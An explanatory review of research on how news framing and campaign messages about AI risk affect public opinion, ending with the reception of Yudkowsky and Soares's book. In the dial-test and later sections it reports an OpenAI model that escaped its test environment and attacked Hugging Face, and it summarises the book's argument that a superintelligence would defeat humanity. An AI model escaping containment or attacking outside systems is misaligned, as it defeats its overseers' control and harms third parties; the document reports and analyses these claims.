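The chatbot experiment suggests that an article has less influence once the subject changes. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) offers clearer evidence from a survey of 2,142 Americans. Some read a paragraph reporting that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, others read one reporting that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does, and a control group read neither.

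Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5. The paragraph about energy savings raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the paragraph about energy use lowered it by 29.4. To some extent, these participants were only repeating what they had just read. The paragraph about energy use had less effect on broader questions. It lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and on participants' own lives by 5.7, though the second result depends on which statistical controls the researchers include. It raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points. Palm and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their article about risks moved opinions of AI's effects by 0.80 points and opinions of federal regulation by 0.21.

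Bad news again changed general opinions more than good news did. Brodeur and colleagues asked readers how positive or negative each paragraph was, and average ratings exceeded 70 in both directions, so the good news was not obviously milder. But good news had more effect on opinions about particular products. It raised support for subsidizing AI-run heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while bad news lowered it by 6.3. Good news also made people keener on an AI thermostat, while bad news had no detectable effect. The good-news paragraph was about buildings, which probably explains much of this difference. A writer who wants people to accept a particular use of AI may do best to describe the benefits of that use.

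Citing a scientist rather than a news report in the paragraph made almost no difference. Participants who read any of the paragraphs rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Perhaps they had learned that the subject was more complicated than they thought. But Brodeur and colleagues measured how informed people felt, and didn't test whether they could explain AI's effect on the environment correctly. The other experiments on whole articles also concentrated on opinions. Hou and colleagues did test comprehension, but only to exclude people who hadn't read carefully.

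Warnings about job losses also affected people's worry more than their policy preferences. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had some of 2,440 American adults read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The text gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, people who read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

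UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. The same page says that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. The apparent difference between 2060 and the other dates may be chance, because a significant result for one date and not for another doesn't establish that their effects differ. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that a writer gains much by giving a disaster an earlier date.

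### Fear and hope about the same danger

Articles about the same danger can also be frightening or hopeful. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna Roniger, describes a master's dissertation at Oxford that compared three articles with a control group in a sample of 1,200 Americans. Roniger wrote all three articles, and each explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article focused on the risks, the hope article stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The hope article was optimistic about preventing disaster, so it was not an example of utopian framing.

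The fear article raised readers' estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. After reading the fear article, 9% of people called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". Readers found the fear article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

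All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. People who felt afraid were more likely to want regulation, and so were people who thought it would work. Roniger thinks the hope article did well partly because it left readers more confident that regulation could work. The fear article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The hope and fear articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

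Roniger cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that choosing a statistical analysis was difficult. The articles differed in more than emotion, and participants reported their own feelings, so the explanations for the results are less certain than the results. Saying you support a pause also takes less effort than campaigning for one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization.

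### Articles that give both sides

Palm and colleagues wrote that few studies had shown the same person both positive and negative arguments about AI, and there is still little evidence on how readers respond to balanced articles. Roniger's mixed article doesn't count as balanced, because it presented the danger as a given.

The closest example is *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, an online experiment by Choi (2023) that used news coverage of both the good and the bad sides of AI. Choi varied whether the effects of AI were near or distant. According to Palm and colleagues' summary, the near version made people see greater risks but not greater benefits. This conflicts somewhat with Menon and Zhang's result, although their text was about job loss alone. Choi's experiment suggests that balanced coverage can still tilt readers towards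 worry, but it mainly compared two time frames, so it doesn't show how a balanced article would compare with a one-sided one.

An older University of Delaware thesis by Obozintsev looked at articles that were positive about AI but also addressed common worries. These articles seemed to improve people's feelings about AI, though perhaps not their other opinions.

A small poll by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gives a more direct hint about the effect of counterarguments. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of 11 short arguments, and then gave a new estimate. In some rounds, counterarguments followed the argument. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Among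 those who changed their estimates, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 tries.

In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. So adding counterarguments may have reversed the effect. But the counterarguments came last, so people may have given them extra weight, and a reply to each one might have changed the result again. The rounds were also separate polls, so the people in them may have differed in other ways. One of the arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, which casts doubt on the ratings.

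The poll also shows why researchers need to count people who move in both directions. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports on ten surveys of 50 people each, who answered questions about human extinction from AI before and after seeing a real media item. On a measure called "Human Extinction Events", awareness of the risk rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item. When the researchers compared people's estimates of how likely extinction was, they treated a fall as no change. By that method, AI Impacts' main round would have an effect on 20% of people, even though nearly as many moved the other way.

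Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a live event that included counterarguments. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then spent about 35 minutes asking Soares to expand on his case and raising counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps AI systems understand human values. Audience questions followed. Among 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

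Most respondents (61%) did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to show a trend. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those new to the subject. The survey did not test whether anyone could explain the arguments better, so the added confidence may not reflect better understanding.

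Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward movement. That number exaggerates the evidence, because it compares no effect with whichever effect fits the data best. A Bayes factor that treats every possible share of upward moves as equally plausible beforehand is about 590. That is still strong evidence that the estimates rose, but it doesn't show why. The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers gave the talk they were testing.

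In November 2025, Stanford researchers gave 503 people in the United States and India briefing materials on AI that outside organizations had checked for balance. They also ran a deliberation on a Colorado AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. Such projects can show what people think after learning about a subject and discussing it, but they can't isolate the effect of a balanced article, because participants do more than read.

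### How long the effects last

None of these experiments measured whether the changes in readers' opinions of AI lasted for days or weeks. Brodeur and colleagues call for research on this question, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't follow people over time.

Research on persuasion in other settings suggests that much of the effect would fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people exchanged messages with an AI or with skilled human persuaders, and researchers contacted them again in September 2026. By then, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a charity donation test, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

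If opinions about AI faded to the same extent, the drop of 0.80 points after Palm and colleagues' article about risks would shrink to about 0.11. This estimate is rough because a conversation is different from an article, and people might remember a first article about an unfamiliar danger longer than an appeal for a familiar charity. Repeated reminders might also keep an opinion from fading, but someone who reads about AI every week also sees articles that point the other way.

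| Framing | Outcome | Size | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday benefits or risks (Palm and colleagues) | Belief that AI's effects will be good, 1 to 7 | +0.40 after benefits, −0.80 after risks | Same survey |
| Doomsday packet (Hou and colleagues) | AI's impact on society | Worse, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 | Same session |
| Progress compared with risk (Silva Luna and colleagues) | Trust in AI, 1 to 7 | +0.43 with a plain description, about 0 with a warm or precise one | Same survey |
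| AI's energy savings or energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment, −100 to 100 | +20.5 after savings, −29.4 after use | Same survey |
| Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced) | Worry about job loss | No increase from earlier dates | Same survey |
| Fearful article on catastrophe (Roniger) | Share who call existential risk "extremely high" | 9%, compared with 2% in the control group | Same survey |
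| Argument with counterarguments (AI Impacts) | Estimated chance of catastrophe | 21 people down, 7 up, 12 unmoved | Same survey |

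## Which warnings move people to act: message tests by campaign groups

A warning can change what people think about AI without getting them to act, for example by signing a petition, so groups that want stricter rules on AI have begun to test which warnings lead to action. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers concluded that campaigners should start with harms people can picture in their own lives, and that a movement built around catastrophe might backfire.

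### How the test ranked the messages

The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from small sets. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages.

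Suppose that one question showed these four messages. The third comes from the test, and the others are invented for illustration.

- AI could take your job within five years.
- A chatbot could become your child's closest friend.
- "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."
- AI could end human life.

Someone who picks the jobs message as most compelling and the extinction message as least compelling reveals five preferences. They rank jobs above the other three messages and extinction below the chatbot and therapist messages, so only the order of the chatbot and therapist messages remains unknown. Fifteen questions therefore give 75 comparisons per person, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A simple score for a message is the percentage of its appearances in which people chose it as most compelling minus the percentage in which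 they chose it as least compelling.

MaxDiff prevents people from calling everything important, as they can with ratings. But three messages are a small sample of what anyone might say about a theme. The therapist message did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme, whose other two messages averaged about zero. Other messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

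The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The success of the jobs messages should also be interpreted cautiously, because people in focus groups worried a lot about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

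### What a ranking leaves out

Respondents had to choose a most compelling message 15 times, even if they would never sign a petition about AI. Their choices rank the 18 messages against each other but don't show whether any of them would move people to act, such as by making a phone call. So the low rank of existential risk doesn't show that warnings about it have no effect. Roniger's three articles about AI catastrophe, for example, all increased support for a federal regulator.

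An average score can also hide a committed minority. A message that people choose as most compelling in 20% of its appearances and least compelling in 40% would score −20. Another with 10% and 15% would score −5 and rank higher, although the first was the favorite twice as often. A protest movement may need a few thousand devoted people more than millions who find its message acceptable. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger brought people like themselves into AI safety, and suggest that such people are unusual.

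Rankings also depend on which messages are tested. The American test had no messages about the environment, which ranked first in a British trial by Social Change Lab, an organization that studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, summarizes the results. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and answered questions about their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction came last in both countries, which makes the American result more believable, but jobs, which came first in the American test, did only moderately well in Britain.

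More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated preference, but the total doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction were less likely to sign. The harm that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

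The founder's post supports the trial with examples from outside it. The largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition that stopped a data center. The comparison is suggestive, but signing a petition is easier than marching. The petitioners also had one local decision to influence, and no such decision could prevent extinction.

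The organizations behind these tests want the public to mobilize. Social Change Lab sought funding for its experiments under the title *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. This aim may have affected which messages they tested and how strongly they stated their conclusions, though it doesn't mean anyone altered the results. In *Messages frames and messengers*, a communications specialist who proposes a shared messaging service for AI safety calls the American paper a single report arguing for one strategy, but still expects further tests to favor messages about present harms.

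### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail, all based on psychological research into other subjects:

- People avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by rejecting the message or clinging to what they already believe. A message as blunt as the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention and then lose them.
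- People have poor intuitions about exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and most people would guess far less. Stories in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves therefore feel unrealistic.
- People lack a personal point of reference. They engage more easily with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

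The message test did not directly examine any of these explanations. That would have required, for example, comparing two messages about the same danger, only one of which mentioned death. The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring the psychology, and they call for controlled experiments.

The results fit the explanation about personal reference best, because jobs and children are part of daily life. They fit the explanation about death less well. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides were reported in news stories about chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk, although both imply death on a huge scale. Even if the explanation mainly concerns people's own deaths, as its defenders could argue, those weapons could kill the person reading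 the message too.

People may also have ranked extinction low because they didn't believe it would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Someone who doesn't believe a warning has no reason to act on it, even if thinking about death doesn't upset them.

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for the researchers because it affected public opinion by showing mass death in a war that had never happened. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If the researchers are right, even a remote danger can move people who know of a real example.

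### One real incident

The polling firm Engagious found something similar by accident in its dial tests. People in a dial test turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences win them over. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

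Engagious recommends telling the story in this order:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch".

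In the July script, the case for worrying about catastrophe was based on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible.

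Like Trippenbach and colleagues, Engagious advises starting with jobs and children, but it keeps catastrophe in the script and uses a recent event to make it believable. This may be the best practical suggestion in any of these tests, because it makes people feel something about the warning and also gives them a reason to believe it.

The evidence for this order is still thin. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious also chose the order before testing began and describes no group that heard the future dangers first, so the tests can't show that the order matters.

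In July, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who only want those rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everybody. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

Engagious also tested a techno-optimistic script, and people doubted its claims about longer lives, more food and a richer economy. They didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Extreme promises, like extreme warnings, can fail because people don't believe them, though a better-written script might have been more convincing.

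Participants in the American MaxDiff test ranked extinction last in October 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and almost a year before a researcher's resignation post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), that post helped millions of people discover that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Extinction's rank may have changed since, but only a new test would show how.

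### Making a distant danger feel close

If remoteness is the problem, a writer could make the same danger feel closer. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried this with an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives. Participants answered questions about their circumstances. The system used the answers to write the opening of a scenario, which participants continued in their own words. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few words that they could accept or ignore.

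The researchers ran two experiments. In one, with 1,007 participants, the main group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funding for training. In the other, with 894 participants, the main group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same general subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

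The table gives the average advantage of the personal story in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

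An advantage of 0.38 means that the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 65% of those who read the expert's story. The gain in closeness was almost the same for both topics, but support for the policy rose much more for satellites. People can evidently feel that a problem touches their own lives without changing their minds about what to do. Some of the difference in policy support between topics may come from how it was measured, because Ashkinaze and colleagues used two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second.

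The comparison with the expert's story is also imperfect because the stories differed in subject as well as in how personal they were. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while participants wrote about their own delayed appointments.

These experiments are the best support so far for the explanation about personal reference, but neither was about AI risk. Most people can imagine a day when their phone's map stops working, but nobody would be alive to experience a day after extinction. A writer would have to describe the weeks before it, when a hospital's computers fail or a bank account disappears. A vivid story would also make an unlikely disaster feel as close as a likely one. If the story gives no probability, readers may become more worried without being better able to judge how worried they should be.

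### Definitions of AI and what people learn from them

The nonprofit FrameWorks Institute wanted to improve understanding as well as support for regulation. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and adding that AI isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are.

In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of five similar definitions. The FrameWorks Institute reported that their understanding improved and that 21% said it had changed, but the pilot had no control group.

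Three later experiments on 7,867 Americans did include a control group. A definition alone didn't seem to be enough to teach people that AI can be biased, and explanations of how the bias gets there worked better. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases had no clear effect. Among people who saw a message describing AI as an echo of powerful people's interests, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group. Explaining how people choose the data and check the results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6%, depending on the version.

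These experiments come closer to measuring understanding than the other message tests do. But FrameWorks also treats reduced fear of extinction as a sign of better understanding. In its interviews and focus groups, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured to hear that AI isn't conscious. That is a poor reason to feel safe, because a program can break into a company's computers without being conscious. FrameWorks ran its survey experiments in 2022 and 2023. Someone who had learned only that AI finds patterns in data would have been badly prepared for the Hugging Face attack.

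One of the recommended examples explains a bias incorrectly. It describes insurers that treat low past spending on health care as a sign of high risk, and so deny Black patients extra care. But a system that gives extra care to high-risk patients would then give these patients more care. It harms Black patients if it mistakes their low spending for good health and rates them as low risk. A reader could accept FrameWorks' conclusion about bias and still misunderstand how the bias arises.

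FrameWorks also counts it as a success that examples from policing, child welfare and health care shifted focus groups away from AI as an existential threat. This is the distraction hypothesis in reverse, since talk of present harms displaced talk of extinction, at least for the length of a conversation.

### Whether to lead with extinction

People can favour leading with concrete harms and still take the risk of extinction seriously, as Trippenbach and colleagues and the technology founder do. They expect public anger about chatbots or lost jobs to produce safety tests, independent audits, incident reports and rules about liability, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. The founder's example is Molly Russell, a British girl whose father spoke publicly after her death about harmful content on Instagram. A coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death.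 The campaign for children's safety helped produce Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content that harmed her.

Concrete harms can also attract people who reject the arguments about extinction risk. One reader of the founder's post replied that they would join a movement against AI's visible harms, but not one focused solely on extinction, because they think the arguments for extinction risk are wrong.

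Both sources acknowledge that the plan could fail. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, and the founder calls the step from narrow harms to broad safeguards unproven. The plan best suits people who would be satisfied with audits and tests. People who believe superintelligent AI would kill everyone want companies not to build it, and a campaign about children and chatbots may never make that demand.

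In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often". Soares argues that listeners notice whether a speaker seems ashamed of a belief or treats it as sensible, and tend to respond in the same way. In a reply to a reader on LessWrong, Soares also criticizes the common argument that AI risk deserves attention even if the chance is tiny. Soares thinks this argument does damage because hardly anyone who has studied the subject considers the chance really small. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly recommends honesty and curiosity over tactics.

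Soares's claim about shame and confidence is plausible but draws on personal experience. The dial tests suggest a limit to it, since an example persuaded conservatives more than the authority of the people giving the warning did.

Some evidence suggests that direct warnings can work. In a pilot study, Noah C. Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read an article may report the change they think the researcher wants, so these figures are probably too high. Roniger's fearful article also raised support for a pause the most, and a pause is the kind of measure that people worried about extinction often want.

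Direct warnings may also suit some audiences better than others. The founder who argues against leading with extinction describes how ControlAI, with a staff of three, used the risk of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. A lawmaker in a private meeting has time to hear the whole argument and ask questions, unlike someone who sees one sentence in a survey.

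A writer can begin with job losses or the Hugging Face attack and say a few paragraphs later that extinction is the greater fear. Soares's argument applies mainly to writing that leaves extinction out. Readers who later learn that a campaign about chatbots was really about extinction may feel manipulated, and none of these tests measured how that would affect their trust.

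## How publishers, reviewers and readers received "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Soares tested the case for blunt warnings in public by publishing a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, and has written about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. The book became a bestseller within weeks. Some reviewers found it frightening and convincing, while one compared it to a Scientology manual.

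### What the title claims

Companies build modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will try to do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this kind of training favors systems that pursue goals effectively, but doesn't let engineers choose the goals. They think an AI much more capable than people would almost certainly end up with goals incompatible with human survival. It would need the resources that people live on, and it would defeat people as reliably as the best chess programs beat them at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments everywhere to halt large-scale development of general AI, perhaps with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

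The book's thesis is narrower than its title. According to *The title is reasonable*, a defense of the book on LessWrong, the thesis covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like today's understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when anyone will build such a system. Someone who reads only the title therefore sees a more extreme claim than the book makes.

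Even with its conditions, the book's thesis is far from the middle of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a researcher could give a low number if they expected someone to make superintelligence safe first, and the thesis doesn't cover that case.

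Yudkowsky and Soares say they didn't mean the title to express complete certainty. In online material quoted in *The title is reasonable*, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend. Similarly, in a remark quoted by the magazine Arc, Soares says that people in a car heading for a cliff shout at the driver to stop rather than propose a talk about "gravity risk". Both comparisons depend on the danger being as obvious as poison or a cliff, which the critics dispute.

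*Eliezer and I wrote a book* (Soares, 2025) gives a more practical reason for being blunt. Many people who are alarmed about AI worry about sounding alarmist, and Soares hoped the book would break the "logjam". The announcement doesn't explain how the authors and their publishers chose the wording.

The two publishers chose different subtitles. The American subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", repeats the title's claim, while the British one, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", presents the book as one side of an argument. A Penguin listing for the British edition used a third, "The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI".

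### How the book reached the bestseller list

Little, Brown, part of the Hachette group, published the book in the United States. The Bookseller's *The Bodley Head signs urgent AI call to action* reports that Will Hammond of the Bodley Head, a British imprint of Penguin, bought the UK and Commonwealth rights from the literary agent Max Brockman. The publisher's description includes the line "the technology may be complex, but the facts are simple". Yudkowsky said that, whatever its sales, the book would be a success if an international treaty stopped AI from becoming more capable and a failure if everyone died, but added that "sales probably help".

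MIRI spent about two decades mainly on technical research before it turned to raising the alarm, and its 2025 campaign concentrated on the book (MIRI, 2025). The authors could have self-published months earlier, but a MIRI employee explained in the comments on *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that they expected a much smaller audience that way. The employee added that publishers usually take three to 20 months longer than theirs did.

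The authors wrote about 60,000 words for a general audience and asked supporters to preorder the book. Preorders count towards a book's first-week sales, which determine whether it enters the bestseller lists. They also influence how many copies the publisher prints, and so how many copies shops have to display. Soares reported the publishers' estimate that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list, and that 20,000 would be "a big deal".

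*Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, told supporters that American orders counted most. It said that ordering about ten copies should be fine, but that the compilers of bestseller lists might penalize bulk orders of more than 50. One supporter reported secondhand that preorders had at one point reached about 5,000.

The book entered the New York Times bestseller lists at number 7 for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction. The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* celebrated this as something that "a large part of this community tried really hard to get to happen". The rankings therefore reflect both public curiosity and the efforts of committed supporters, and nobody can separate the two without knowing who bought the copies. The publishers' total sales figures are not public.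 A commenter on the post asked what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews. On Apple Books, buyers rated it 4.7 out of 5 on average, but there were only 78 ratings.

### Whose praise the authors collected

The book's endorsements came from an unusually varied group of people. MIRI listed endorsements from the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, the biologist George Church, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials. The actor Stephen Fry called it "the most important book I've read for years".

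In MIRI's essay on courage, Soares described how he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for the book. Emails to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment. Most people they could reach through a distant acquaintance endorsed the book. They also approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time.

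Soares took this as good evidence that people will listen to blunt warnings. It is some evidence, because these people had reputations to protect and several had no earlier connection with MIRI. But praise for the book isn't always agreement with its title, and two of the endorsements on its website could have come from someone who put the risk of extinction at 5%. Schneier recommends it as a book about "the very real risks of AI", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, says it raises "an incredibly serious issue".

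By June 2025, members of Congress had praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. One of Soares's friends, who had helped draft a failed California bill on AI safety, admitted that the book's endorsements changed their view of what Washington was ready to hear. The friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have mentioned extinction more openly, since what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

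### What the reviewers judged

Two British newspaper critics assessed the book's argument and were persuaded, or nearly so. David Shariatmadari wrote in the Guardian that the book was clear, though its conclusions were hard to accept, and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. Tom Whipple of the Times found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong. The trade reviews, which help shops and libraries decide what to stock, were also favorable. Kirkus and Booklist praised the book, and Publishers Weekly found it frightening but noted that it gave little space to opposing views.

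Several less convinced reviewers had trouble with the same part of the argument. They could accept that a superintelligent AI would be able to kill everyone, but wanted more reason to think that it would. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that people would lose to a superintelligence that made long-term plans and had no particular wish for them to live happily. The reviewer wanted the authors to defend their other assumptions properly, and also to hire a better editor. The review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, admires the prose but lists three questions that the authors leave open:

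- How hard is it to make AI pursue the goals people intend?
- Would an AI with other goals succeed in overthrowing humanity?
- What will happen before the first superhuman AI exists?

The last question matters because weaker systems might give people warnings, or help them to make stronger systems safe.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that the book instead offers thought experiments and unexamined premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published the piece on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, after critics of the company had told them their work would destroy the world. Direct evidence of human extinction can't exist in advance, so Reason's demand, taken strictly, would rule out any warning about it.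 But researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems, such as whether training gives an AI goals that its makers didn't want. All these reviewers wrote before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, an incident that bears on how well companies can contain their systems.

James Ball's Spectator review, *The end is nigh* (2025), was one of the most hostile, and it covered the argument, the style, the authors and their proposals. Ball thought the authors explained current AI well but skipped over the route to superintelligence and the reasons safeguards would fail. Each chapter opens with a parable, such as one about alien birds that care how many stones are in their nests. Ball compared the parables to "a school play about road safety" and noted that sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser character and then die horribly.

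Ball was more worried by the proposal that nuclear powers should threaten to attack any country that carries out forbidden AI research, because that might start the kind of catastrophe the proposal is meant to prevent. The Spectator also published the opposite verdict from Paul Wood, who called the book important and urged people to consider its arguments while they still could.

Other hostile reviewers wrote more about the authors and their manner. Gareth Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, says that Yudkowsky confuses a human obsession with death with a modern fear of a technological god. Even if this explains why Yudkowsky believes the book's thesis, it can't show that the thesis is false. Grace Byron of the Washington Post, in a review reprinted as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, explains the argument about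 AI that people grow and don't understand, but judges the book largely on tone. Byron writes that the parables "sometimes read like gibberish" and that the authors come across as "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Stephen Marche, who made the comparison with Scientology in the New York Times, also likened reading the book to being stuck in a room with students on their first mushroom trip.

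In the Atlantic, Adam Becker found the book rambling and condescending, and thought it failed to make a scientific case. But he wrote that its authors, unlike many loud forecasters of AI's future, were sincere people who were "just wrong".

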